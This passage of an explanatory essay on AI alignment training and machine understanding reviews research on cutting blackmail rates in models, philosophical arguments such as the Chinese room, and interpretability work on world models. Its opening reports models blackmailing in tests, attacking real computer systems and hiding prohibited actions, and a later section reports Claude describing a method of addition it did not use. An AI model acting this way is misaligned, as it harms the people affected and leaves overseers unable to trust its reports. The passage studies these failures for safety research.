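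They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations, which lowered the rate only slightly, to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when they rewrote the examples so that the AI also discussed its values and why it was declining. It fell to about 1% when they used nearly three times as much of this rewritten data.

Training on 3 million tokens of conversations, instead of 85 million, gave the same improvement. In these conversations a user, rather than an AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated check for misbehaviour, on which training with near-copies of the test had made no real difference. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the misalignment rate was 19%.

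Training a model on near-copies of a test is like adding more pictures with the same watermark. It raises the score on that test without showing whether the model has learned anything broader, and it makes the test less useful for finding out. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

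Training on documents can also shape a model's values. Training on texts about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well, cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. The reduction lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. The same examples of good behaviour fit many sets of values, much as the pictures of stars and moons fit several rules, and the documents help determine which set a model learns.

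Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. They found that even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Claude Opus 4.5 still did this.

Seven months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging about such work at Anthropic in general. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov's successes came from searching many datasets, most of which worked less well. Checking whether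 a new dataset has worked is also getting harder, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning.

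## What would count as understanding?

Two people can watch a model answer the same questions and disagree about whether it understands the subject, because they mean different things by "understand". *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds.

One program, LOOK-UP, stores a table of observations and returns the distance listed for that time. The other, EQUATION, calculates the distance from

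*d* = ½*gt*²

where *t* is the time and *g* is the strength of gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air resistance, which affected the observations in the table.

LOOK-UP understands falling objects better if understanding just means doing well on the test. If understanding depends on what is inside the program, EQUATION understands them better, because it contains the relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains only a list of results. Running the test again won't settle the disagreement, because both sides already accept the scores.

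### Ability or structure

Chen and colleagues sort accounts of understanding into two main families. On an ability-based account, a system understands something if it can perform the right tasks, such as making predictions or solving problems. On what they call a model-based account, it needs the right internal structure, and good answers are only evidence of that structure.

Someone who holds an ability-based account needn't prefer LOOK-UP, because they can ask about a time that isn't in the table. If the table covers only whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. But a slightly better version of LOOK-UP could average the neighbouring entries. Ignoring air resistance, an object falls 19.6 metres in 2 seconds and 44.1 metres in 3, which average to 31.9 metres, only 4% too high. New questions that closely resemble the old ones may therefore fail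 to distinguish the two programs.

It is also hard to tell which ability a finite set of answers demonstrates. EQUATION's successes might show that it understands falling objects in general, or only compact objects falling in a vacuum. Looking inside the program helps, but structure isn't enough by itself either. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it. We would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. Similarly, a probe can find the right answer inside a language model that doesn't use that answer.

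### What if things had been different?

The philosopher James Woodward has proposed a more demanding test of ability. People often say that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected. As Chen and colleagues explain, Woodward takes this to mean being able to answer the question "What if things had been different?" Someone who understands a system can say how changing one part would affect the others, or why it would make no difference.

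Suppose we drop the object on the Moon, where *g* is about 1.6. EQUATION needs only the new value of *g* to give the right distance after 2 seconds, 3.2 metres. The table still gives 19.6, with or without averaging. If we double the object's mass, EQUATION gives the same distance as before, which is correct when there is no air. If we attach a parachute, it again gives the same distance, which is badly wrong. By Woodward's test, then, EQUATION has some understanding of gravity and none of air resistance. (Philosophers disagree about whether a formula that isn't strictly true can provide understanding at all. Those who think it can point to frictionless planes and other deliberate simplifications that help scientists.)

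Under this test, understanding depends on how a model behaves outside the training data, because the data record only what happened. A model trained on the pneumonia records, for example, could predict deaths accurately without being able to predict how asthmatics would fare at home. A what-if question often describes a case where a correlation that held in all the examples no longer holds, which is when a shortcut and the intended rule give different answers.

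Language models complicate this, because people write about what-ifs too. An astronaut dropped a hammer and a feather on the Moon in 1971, and a model could just repeat one of the many descriptions of what happened. To rule this out, a tester needs a change that nobody has written about.

### History and experience

Some people would also require that a system acquired its abilities in a certain way. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex over many conversations. A second Alex, whom the system has never talked to, is so similar that talking to her instead would have left the system in exactly the same state. It may seem that the system understands the first Alex but not the second. If so, understanding depends partly on history, since nothing in the system's present structure or abilities fits one Alex better than the other.

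Others think that understanding sometimes requires conscious experience. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that the girl hasn't experienced it, even if she knows what the word means. And someone who knows that the Sun has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth may still learn something from seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn.

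Experience may matter only because it helps people build the right internal model, in which case a machine might get that model some other way. A feeling of understanding is also unreliable, since people often have it when they are wrong. But anyone who insists that understanding requires consciousness can judge current AI models without testing what they know. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that philosophers and cognitive scientists increasingly agree that these models are unlikely to be conscious.

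### The Chinese room

The best-known argument against machine understanding comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. People pass him sheets of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching some shapes to others and handing back more shapes. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and the shapes he hands back are answers. The argument runs:

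1. The man does what a computer does when it runs a program.
2. His answers are as good as a native speaker's.
3. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
4. So running a program isn't enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

Searle's critics usually answer with what he calls the systems reply. They argue that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and his notes. The whole system understands Chinese, they say, and the man no more needs to understand it than a single component of a computer does.

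Searle responds by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. A defender can say that his head now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle finds this absurd, because the English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

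Neither side can win this exchange without assuming part of what it wants to prove. Searle accuses his critics of insisting, without argument, that the system must understand because it answers well. But his own response assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, nothing inside that person does either, and defenders of the systems reply deny this.

The picture of a man with a rule book also makes the process seem much simpler than it would be. A model with 70 billion weights does roughly 140 billion additions and multiplications for each token. At one operation a second, the man would need about 4,400 years to produce a token. Searle would say that the amount of work is irrelevant, because the man would still only be shuffling symbols. But our intuitions about a process on that scale are hard to trust.

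Searle says that machines can think, because brains are machines, although people often take him to have argued that they can't. He holds that brains produce understanding through their particular physical powers, and that a program has no such powers of its own. If he is right, no test score could show that a program understands. His argument also gives us no reason to expect a program to fail any particular test.

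### The machine that memorised every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine whose programmers have written down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin the way this one has, picks one at random and types its next line. It would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If he's right, the capacity to answer sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its answers.

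All the machine's intelligence comes from its programmers. Block compares it to a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by playing each one's moves against the other. Clever Hans similarly relied on his questioners' arithmetic.

The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself calculates its size, starting with about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposing, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows longer messages and estimates that the table would need about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. For comparison, the observable universe has a volume of about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than any known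 particle.

Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. That seems right, but it limits what we can learn from the argument about real systems. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it can hold only a negligible fraction of the possible conversations. If it responds sensibly to nearly all of them, it must be doing something other than looking up its replies.

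Millière and Buckner agree that language models aren't literally machines of Block's kind. Models memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity for this is limited, and they also produce text that isn't in their training data. Size alone doesn't rule out a more careful sceptic's claim that models fill in the gaps between memorised examples, like the table that averages its neighbouring entries.

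McDermott also questions whether the giant table would be unintelligent. Suppose a program really did reproduce a human mind, and an automatic procedure worked out its reply to every possible conversation in advance and stored the results. McDermott argues that the table would be an optimised version of the program, so anyone who credits the program with mental states should credit the table with them too. Not everyone will accept this, since the table does none of the program's work when it answers. But if that work was done earlier, the objection that the table only looks things up is less decisive than it sounds.

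### Symbols and an octopus

Searle's man can match Chinese symbols to each other, but he can't connect them to hamburgers. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is the connection between a system's symbols and the things they refer to. A dictionary explains each word with other words, so someone who knew none of them could look up definitions forever without learning what any word refers to. A model that learns only from text seems to be in the same position.

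Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a version of this argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns to predict one islander's replies from patterns in the messages. Eventually it cuts the cable and replies in that person's place.

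Small talk goes well. When the other islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can send back the sort of praise it has seen before. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller's reasoning is roughly this:

1. The meaning of words lies in their relation to something outside language, in particular to what speakers want to communicate.
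2. A system that learns only to predict text receives only the words.
3. The words alone don't reveal that relation.
4. So the system can't learn what the words mean.

The bear is no longer a good example, because current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. They have learned from far more text than one pair of islanders could produce. But Bender and Koller can reply that the octopus has merely tapped more cables, and their conclusion about meaning doesn't depend on the octopus giving bad advice.

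A year later Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". "Stochastic" refers to the chance involved in choosing each token. People often use the phrase to mean that models repeat their training data, but Millière and Buckner point out that the paper's main argument was about meaning. Evidence that models write new sentences therefore answers the claim that they repeat their training data, but not the paper's argument.

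### Three ways to connect words to the world

One reply to Bender and Koller is that meaning doesn't always need a link to things outside language. According to conceptual role theory, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill argue that models can learn these relations from text. They note that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though no such machine exists.

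Conceptual role theory works better for "perpetual motion machine" than for "coconut". Block, who helped develop the theory, thought the web of concepts had to connect to perception at one end and action at the other. It is also unclear whether learning which words go together amounts to learning which statements support or rule out others.

Another reply is that words do need a link to the world, but models inherit one. Following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, many people think that a name refers to someone because of a chain of use leading back to that person. A child who knows almost nothing about Napoleon can still ask who Napoleon was. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in the same way, if the model counts as part of the community that uses them.

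Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) retells Putnam's story of an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. Most people would say the ant has not made a picture of Churchill. A model's sentences about Churchill are more plausibly about him than the track is, because they derive from sentences by people who knew who he was. But Kripke held that speakers must also intend to use a name as the people they learned it from did, and philosophers disagree about whether a model can meet that condition or needs to.

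Even if a model's words refer to things, reference requires much less than understanding. Putnam's word "elm" referred to elms, though he admitted he couldn't tell an elm from a beech.

The third reply is to train models on images and let them act. Searle considered this in 1980, when critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera. He replied that the man in the room could receive symbols from the camera and send out symbols that moved the robot's legs without knowing what any of them were for.

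Millière and Buckner also doubt that cameras and bodies are the answer, but they are more optimistic about text. They draw on an argument by Mollo and Millière that if training kept an internal state because it helped the model get facts about the world right, then its function is to represent those facts, which it can do well or badly. Post-training that rewards factual accuracy could produce such states in a text-only model, while a camera would not help a model whose training never depended on getting the world right. Similarly, if the islander reported whether each catapult worked, and the octopus changed its advice when one collapsed, the octopus's messages would depend on how real coconut catapults behave as well as on earlier messages.

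### Why evidence doesn't end the argument

Millière and Buckner think many of these disputes persist because people start from different, often unstated, views of language and mind. Those views determine which evidence counts. Someone who believes that meaning requires direct contact with the world can deny that a text-only model understands based on a description of its training data, while a conceptual role theorist has to study the trained model to find out which roles it has learned.

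Whether a model reasons also depends on what counts as reasoning. On a demanding view, people reason only when they take their premises to support their conclusion, which requires them to have beliefs. On a less demanding view, a system reasons if it applies a general procedure that works the same way whatever the subject. If researchers found such a procedure inside a model, it would be strong evidence of reasoning on the second view but would settle very little on the first, because it would leave open whether the model has beliefs.

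Keller and Eisenmann identify another source of disagreement, the assumption that a system either has a mental capacity at the human level or lacks it altogether. On that assumption, a model's failure on one altered puzzle would prove that it doesn't understand at all. But people understand things to different degrees. Searle says this about his own English, French and German, though he puts the computer's understanding at zero.

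### Asking a question that has an answer

Chen and colleagues suggest naming the system, the subject and the standard before asking whether a system understands. Without these, a question like "Does the model understand pneumonia?" can lead to an argument about words. In the pneumonia project, the system could be a neural network trained on the hospital records, the subject could be which patients die under current care, and the standard could be ranking new patients correctly. The project's networks were good at this ranking, so by that standard they understand the subject fairly well.

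Now change the subject to what treatment does for asthmatics, and the standard to Woodward's. A network that learned only from the records fails.

The answer can also depend on what the system includes. Chen and colleagues allow a system to include both people and programs. The project's readable rules were wrong about asthma too, but a doctor reading them could spot the mistake. Together, the rules and the doctor could answer the what-if question correctly.

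Exam results are also easier to interpret when we specify the standard for understanding. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which law graduates must pass to practise. When a person scores that well, it is good evidence that they have other abilities a lawyer needs, such as handling unfamiliar cases. We can't assume that these abilities go together in a model, so a claim that GPT-4 understands law needs separate evidence for each one.

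If understanding requires conscious experience, the question remains open, because there is no accepted way to measure that experience. On Searle's view, no answer from a program could prove that it understands. Ability and internal structure are easier to investigate. Researchers can test a model on changes it wasn't trained on, and look inside it to see whether learning to predict has produced anything like EQUATION's formula.

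## Can prediction alone produce a model of the world?

Pretraining rewards a network only for predicting well, so nothing guarantees that it will end up with a formula like EQUATION's. But the shortest way to predict varied data can be to represent whatever generates it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. A list of the best routes from every intersection to every other would have about 21 million entries. A map needs only the 9,846 stretches of street, and anyone with the map can work out the routes. On the compression account of learning, the map becomes the better description once a network has seen enough routes.

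Training might still produce something other than a map, because many other rules predict almost as well. Researchers have therefore looked in trained networks for world models, which are internal representations that the system uses and whose structure matches what they represent. *MetaOthello* (2026) separates two uses of the term. In studies of what networks represent, it usually means a record of the current state, such as where a taxi is. In reinforcement learning, it means a model of what each action leads to, such as where the taxi will be after a left turn.

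### The Othello board

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The training data contained only lists of the squares played, such as C5 and E3, in 20 million games of random legal moves, with no board or rules. The model learned to predict the next square in each list.

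In new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to read each square's contents from the network's activations. Probes on the best layer got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network.

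To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network finish its computation. If the network was using the board, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the edited board. They counted every missing or extra move as an error. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. In positions that legal play can never reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. No training game contained those positions, so the network can't have memorised what to do in them.

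Their probes were themselves small networks, and simpler probes, with one weight per activation, got over 20% of squares wrong. The more complex probes may therefore have computed much of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used simple probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", from the view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that these probes were over 99% accurate. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. A simple probe can't compute this exclusive-or from separate facts about whose disc it is and whose turn it is.

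Later studies found similar representations in other networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found that larger language models had very similar board representations. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes chess networks in which editing the internal representation of the pieces changes the predicted moves.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng has cited the Othello work to support the claim that "LLMs build world models". *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the edits show the model represents the board in a way that affects its predictions. But it argues that calling this a world model doesn't establish any broader understanding. That seems right, since an Othello board has only 64 squares and every move is in the input.

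### From memorising sums to computing them

Networks can learn general rules as well as facts such as a board position. The best-studied case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. On a 113-hour clock, 55 + 71 is 126 − 113, or 13. There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, such sums, few enough for a network to memorise.

Nanda and another group of colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on some of these sums in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Beckmann and Queloz report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that the network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump *grokking*.

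The network had learned to treat each number as a turn around a circle. The number 55 is 55/113 of a full turn, and adding 71 means turning another 71/113. The total is more than a full turn and ends at 13, so the subtraction of 113 takes care of itself. The network combined the turns using formulas such as

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

It then scored every possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* by adding up

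cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

for several values of *k*, which sets how many times faster the circle turns. The right answer scores 1 at every *k*.

Using several speeds makes the right answer stand out. At *k* = 1, the right answer to 55 + 71, which is 13, scores 1 and the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is too close to tell them apart reliably. At *k* = 50, a speed chosen for illustration, 14 scores −0.94, but another wrong answer, 22, scores 0.99. Adding the scores from both speeds gives 2 for 13, 1.87 for 22 and 0.06 for 14. The network used five speeds, which separated the right answer more clearly.

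The researchers switched off parts of the network at different stages of training and found that the jump was less sudden than it looked. The circle method had been forming gradually while the network still relied on memorised sums. Accuracy on new sums rose once training had removed the memorised ones. This happened only when training also penalised large weights, so it depended on pressure towards simplicity as well as the goal of predicting well.

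Like EQUATION, this network computes its answers. But it has no input for the size of the clock, so it can't switch from 113 hours to 12 the way EQUATION can switch to a new value for gravity. Beckmann and Queloz call this kind of ability crystallised, meaning that the network can apply a principle it learned in training, but that doesn't show it could work out a new one for an unfamiliar problem.

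### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Large language models also calculate, though less tidily. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum at about 92. Other paths compute exactly that the sum ends in 5 and that its last two digits are 95. The estimate and the final digit would be enough here, because the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

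Asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Claude's training text contains many explanations of that method and presumably none of the computation Claude actually used. Learning to add and learning to explain addition were separate prediction tasks, and nothing in pretraining made the explanation match the computation. A model's account of its method is therefore weak evidence of how it reached an answer.

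The same paths can help with many pairs of numbers, so they aren't a table of memorised sums. But they show that a model can get arithmetic right without having one compact procedure for it.

### Good directions from an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks trained on routes through Manhattan had learned the map. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes between them, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. Given new start and end points, a network trained on the shortest routes produced the shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly all its turns were legal, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection.

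Those signs can mislead. In a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random without looking at the board will make a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A tester may have to look many moves ahead to tell two positions apart.

The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. In one test, two different routes lead to the same intersection, with the same destination. A network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. In the other test, the routes end in different states, and the network should accept the continuations that are legal in one but not in the other. Each row of this table is a network trained on a different kind of route:

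| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Accepts the same continuations | Finds the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The low scores in the last column are a partly unfair measure of the first two networks. A network trained only on efficient routes should give a legal but wasteful turn a probability near zero. This doesn't explain the 10% in the first row, because the shortest way onward doesn't depend on how the taxi reached the intersection.

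Even the network trained on random routes had an incoherent map. The researchers tried to draw the map implied by its directions, adding streets that don't exist only when they couldn't otherwise fit a route. They had to add streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional errors can't explain this, because true routes with errors added at the same rate produced a much better map.

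The researchers tested the practical effect by forcing detours, sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with the legal turn it had rated least likely. With 1% of turns replaced, the network trained on shortest routes produced a valid route 66% of the time, down from 99% without detours. With 10% replaced, it succeeded only 6% of the time. The network trained on random routes still succeeded 93% of the time with half the turns replaced. Its training data included many examples of getting back from an odd place, which shortest routes never contain.

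The same contrast appeared in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on these tests, but one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves. The championship network was also trained on far fewer games, about 112,000 instead of 20 million, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force

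*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

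They tested how the network learned something new. Someone who knew Newton's law could use a few measurements of force to work out the rest. The researchers trained the network further on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, but it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. A model that started from the true positions, velocities and masses recovered the right law.

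A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network couldn't have inferred that mass from positions. The researchers therefore included two force measurements from each test system in the training data, so the network had to infer only the effect of distance.

They ran a similar test on Othello. They gave positions arbitrary yes-or-no labels, with the same label for identical boards, and trained networks on a small sample. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, and one without that training scored 0.71. This shows that a network may not use the board when it learns a different task. The result is consistent with the editing experiment, which showed that a network used the board to predict moves.

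Later work partly overturned the result about orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that part of the problem was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, and the network began training without any information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Even after 20 billion tokens of training, it had learned only a rough arrangement of the bins. Without accurate positions, it couldn't work out distances or a force that depends on them.

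Liu and colleagues gave a transformer plain coordinates instead, and added noise to the earlier positions in training so that small errors wouldn't build up. When it could look far back along the orbit, it fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it represented Newtonian forces. The reason is that, for short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

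Two positions give the network very little of a curve to extend, so it needs the acceleration, which depends on gravity.

Transformers can therefore learn Newton's law from orbits, but they don't need it to predict orbits accurately, because an ellipse also predicts them well. The design of the network determined whether it learned the ellipse or the force law, and the researchers chose that design knowing which law they wanted.

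### What a capable agent must have learned

The taxi networks with the least coherent maps also performed worst on detours, which suggests that an agent needs a good world model to handle enough changes. Two theorems from Google DeepMind make this idea precise.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent whose decisions, such as forecasts, do not affect the outcome. If those decisions remain nearly the best possible under a large enough set of changes to the world, they contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate model of the relevant causes and effects. The closer the agent is to perfect, the more accurate the reconstruction.

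The proof looks for the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an agent forecasts whether a pneumonia patient with asthma will die, and earns a point for being right. Imagine that a share *q* of these patients will die whatever happens, and that the hospital sends the rest home, where a proportion *p* of them die. The agent should switch from "survive" to "die" when

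*q* + (1 − *q*)*p* = 0.5

If the agent switches at *q* = 1/3, then *p* must be 0.25, the death rate at home in the invented hospital example. An agent that switches at the right point must have information about the effects of actions, which the hospital's records lacked.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can achieve many goals in one unchanging world. The goals can have up to *n* steps, and the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If an action leads to some result with probability *P*, an observer can estimate *P* from the agent's choices with an error of at most

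√(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, such as getting a stiff door open at most 60 times in 100 tries or more than 60 times. A competent agent will pursue the more achievable goal, so varying the threshold of 60 shows how likely each try is to succeed. With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 for goals of 10 steps, 0.07 for 100 steps and 0.02 for 1,000.

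The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent can always choose the best action without having learned any of the probabilities.

Both theorems are about what an agent can do, and they apply however it was trained. They show that if prediction produces a capable agent, that agent must have learned a model of the world, but they don't show that prediction will produce a capable agent.

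Current systems don't strictly meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem. It requires an agent that can see the whole state of its world, a finite number of states that can all be reached from one another, and probabilities that never change. A coding agent sees only part of a computer system, and it may delete a file that nobody can restore, which makes the earlier state unreachable. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to worlds that an agent can only partly see. Richens and colleagues also ran tests in a small artificial world with 20 states. They could still recover an accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, when those agents did well on average.

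We can therefore reasonably expect an agent that reliably completes long programming tasks to have learned a good deal about how programs behave. The theorem gives less reason to expect that it has learned how likely rare events are. If a result has a probability of 0.001, the bound for goals of 100 steps allows an error of nearly 0.005, about five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues add that their proof shows that the agent's choices contain a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

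### Concepts, states of the world and principles

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding, all of which involve connecting things. At the first level, a model has a concept if it connects different descriptions of the same thing. For example, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they fixed the pattern's strength at ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

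The second level connects concepts into facts about the state of the world, such as which city the bridge is in or which discs are black. At the third level, a principle connects many facts, as the circle method does for modular addition. The network that predicted orbits made accurate predictions without learning the principle behind them. The taxi networks usually got the current intersection right, but they didn't connect intersections into a coherent map.

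One model can work at different levels on different tasks and use several methods on the same task. Beckmann and Queloz call language models a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side. The Othello network represents the board, but it also uses narrow rules, such as one that updates certain squares only when someone plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. It seems to rely less on its representation of the board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough by then.

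People also use shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at noticing and overruling them. In a language model, a worse method can override a better one. Researchers have found one mechanism that correctly detects whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whatever the subject, and another that responds to whether the statements are plausible. The second mechanism makes the model less likely to accept a valid argument with implausible statements, such as "All apples are vegetation, and all vegetation is an institution, so some apples are institutions."

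## How well do tests tell understanding from imitation?

A language model may use a sound method and a crude one at the same time, so a right answer doesn't show which of them produced it. Teachers have a similar problem with students, yet they can usually tell from an hour-long exam who has understood a year-long course. We need to know why such an exam works on people to know whether it also works on a model.

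### Why a few questions are enough for people

A haiku has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. If a student can explain this and write one, we conclude that they understand haiku, without testing them on every other poem. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that this inference works because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one example is enough to reveal the mistake.

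Suppose an exam shows ten poems and asks which are haiku. There are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to answer. If everyone believes that a haiku is either three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, which is the right pattern, three lines of 5, 8 and 5, or any three lines, two poems are enough to tell who is right. People who believe in 5-8-5 will reject a 5-7-5 poem, and people who accept any three lines will accept a 4-4-4 poem. But if a system might answer in any of the 1,024 ways, getting those two poems right still leaves 256 ways it could answer the other eight, only one of which is entirely correct.

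Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. An interpretation *f* of a concept labels every relevant piece of text 1 (valid) or 0 (not valid). The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if it is the smallest set for which

*f* in *F*_h and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S* together imply *f* = *f*\*

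If *F*_l is the set of interpretations that language models can have, the exam is valid for models when *F*_l = *F*_h, though it is enough for *F*_l to contain nothing outside *F*_h. If a model answers every question in a keystone correctly but still has the wrong interpretation, it has what they call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

### Explaining a rhyme and missing it

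They looked for such cases by testing seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first defined the concept, and this definition was the keystone. It then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

GPT-4o, for instance, clearly and correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When it had to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

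The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They got just over a quarter of the questions wrong when judging examples, a rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

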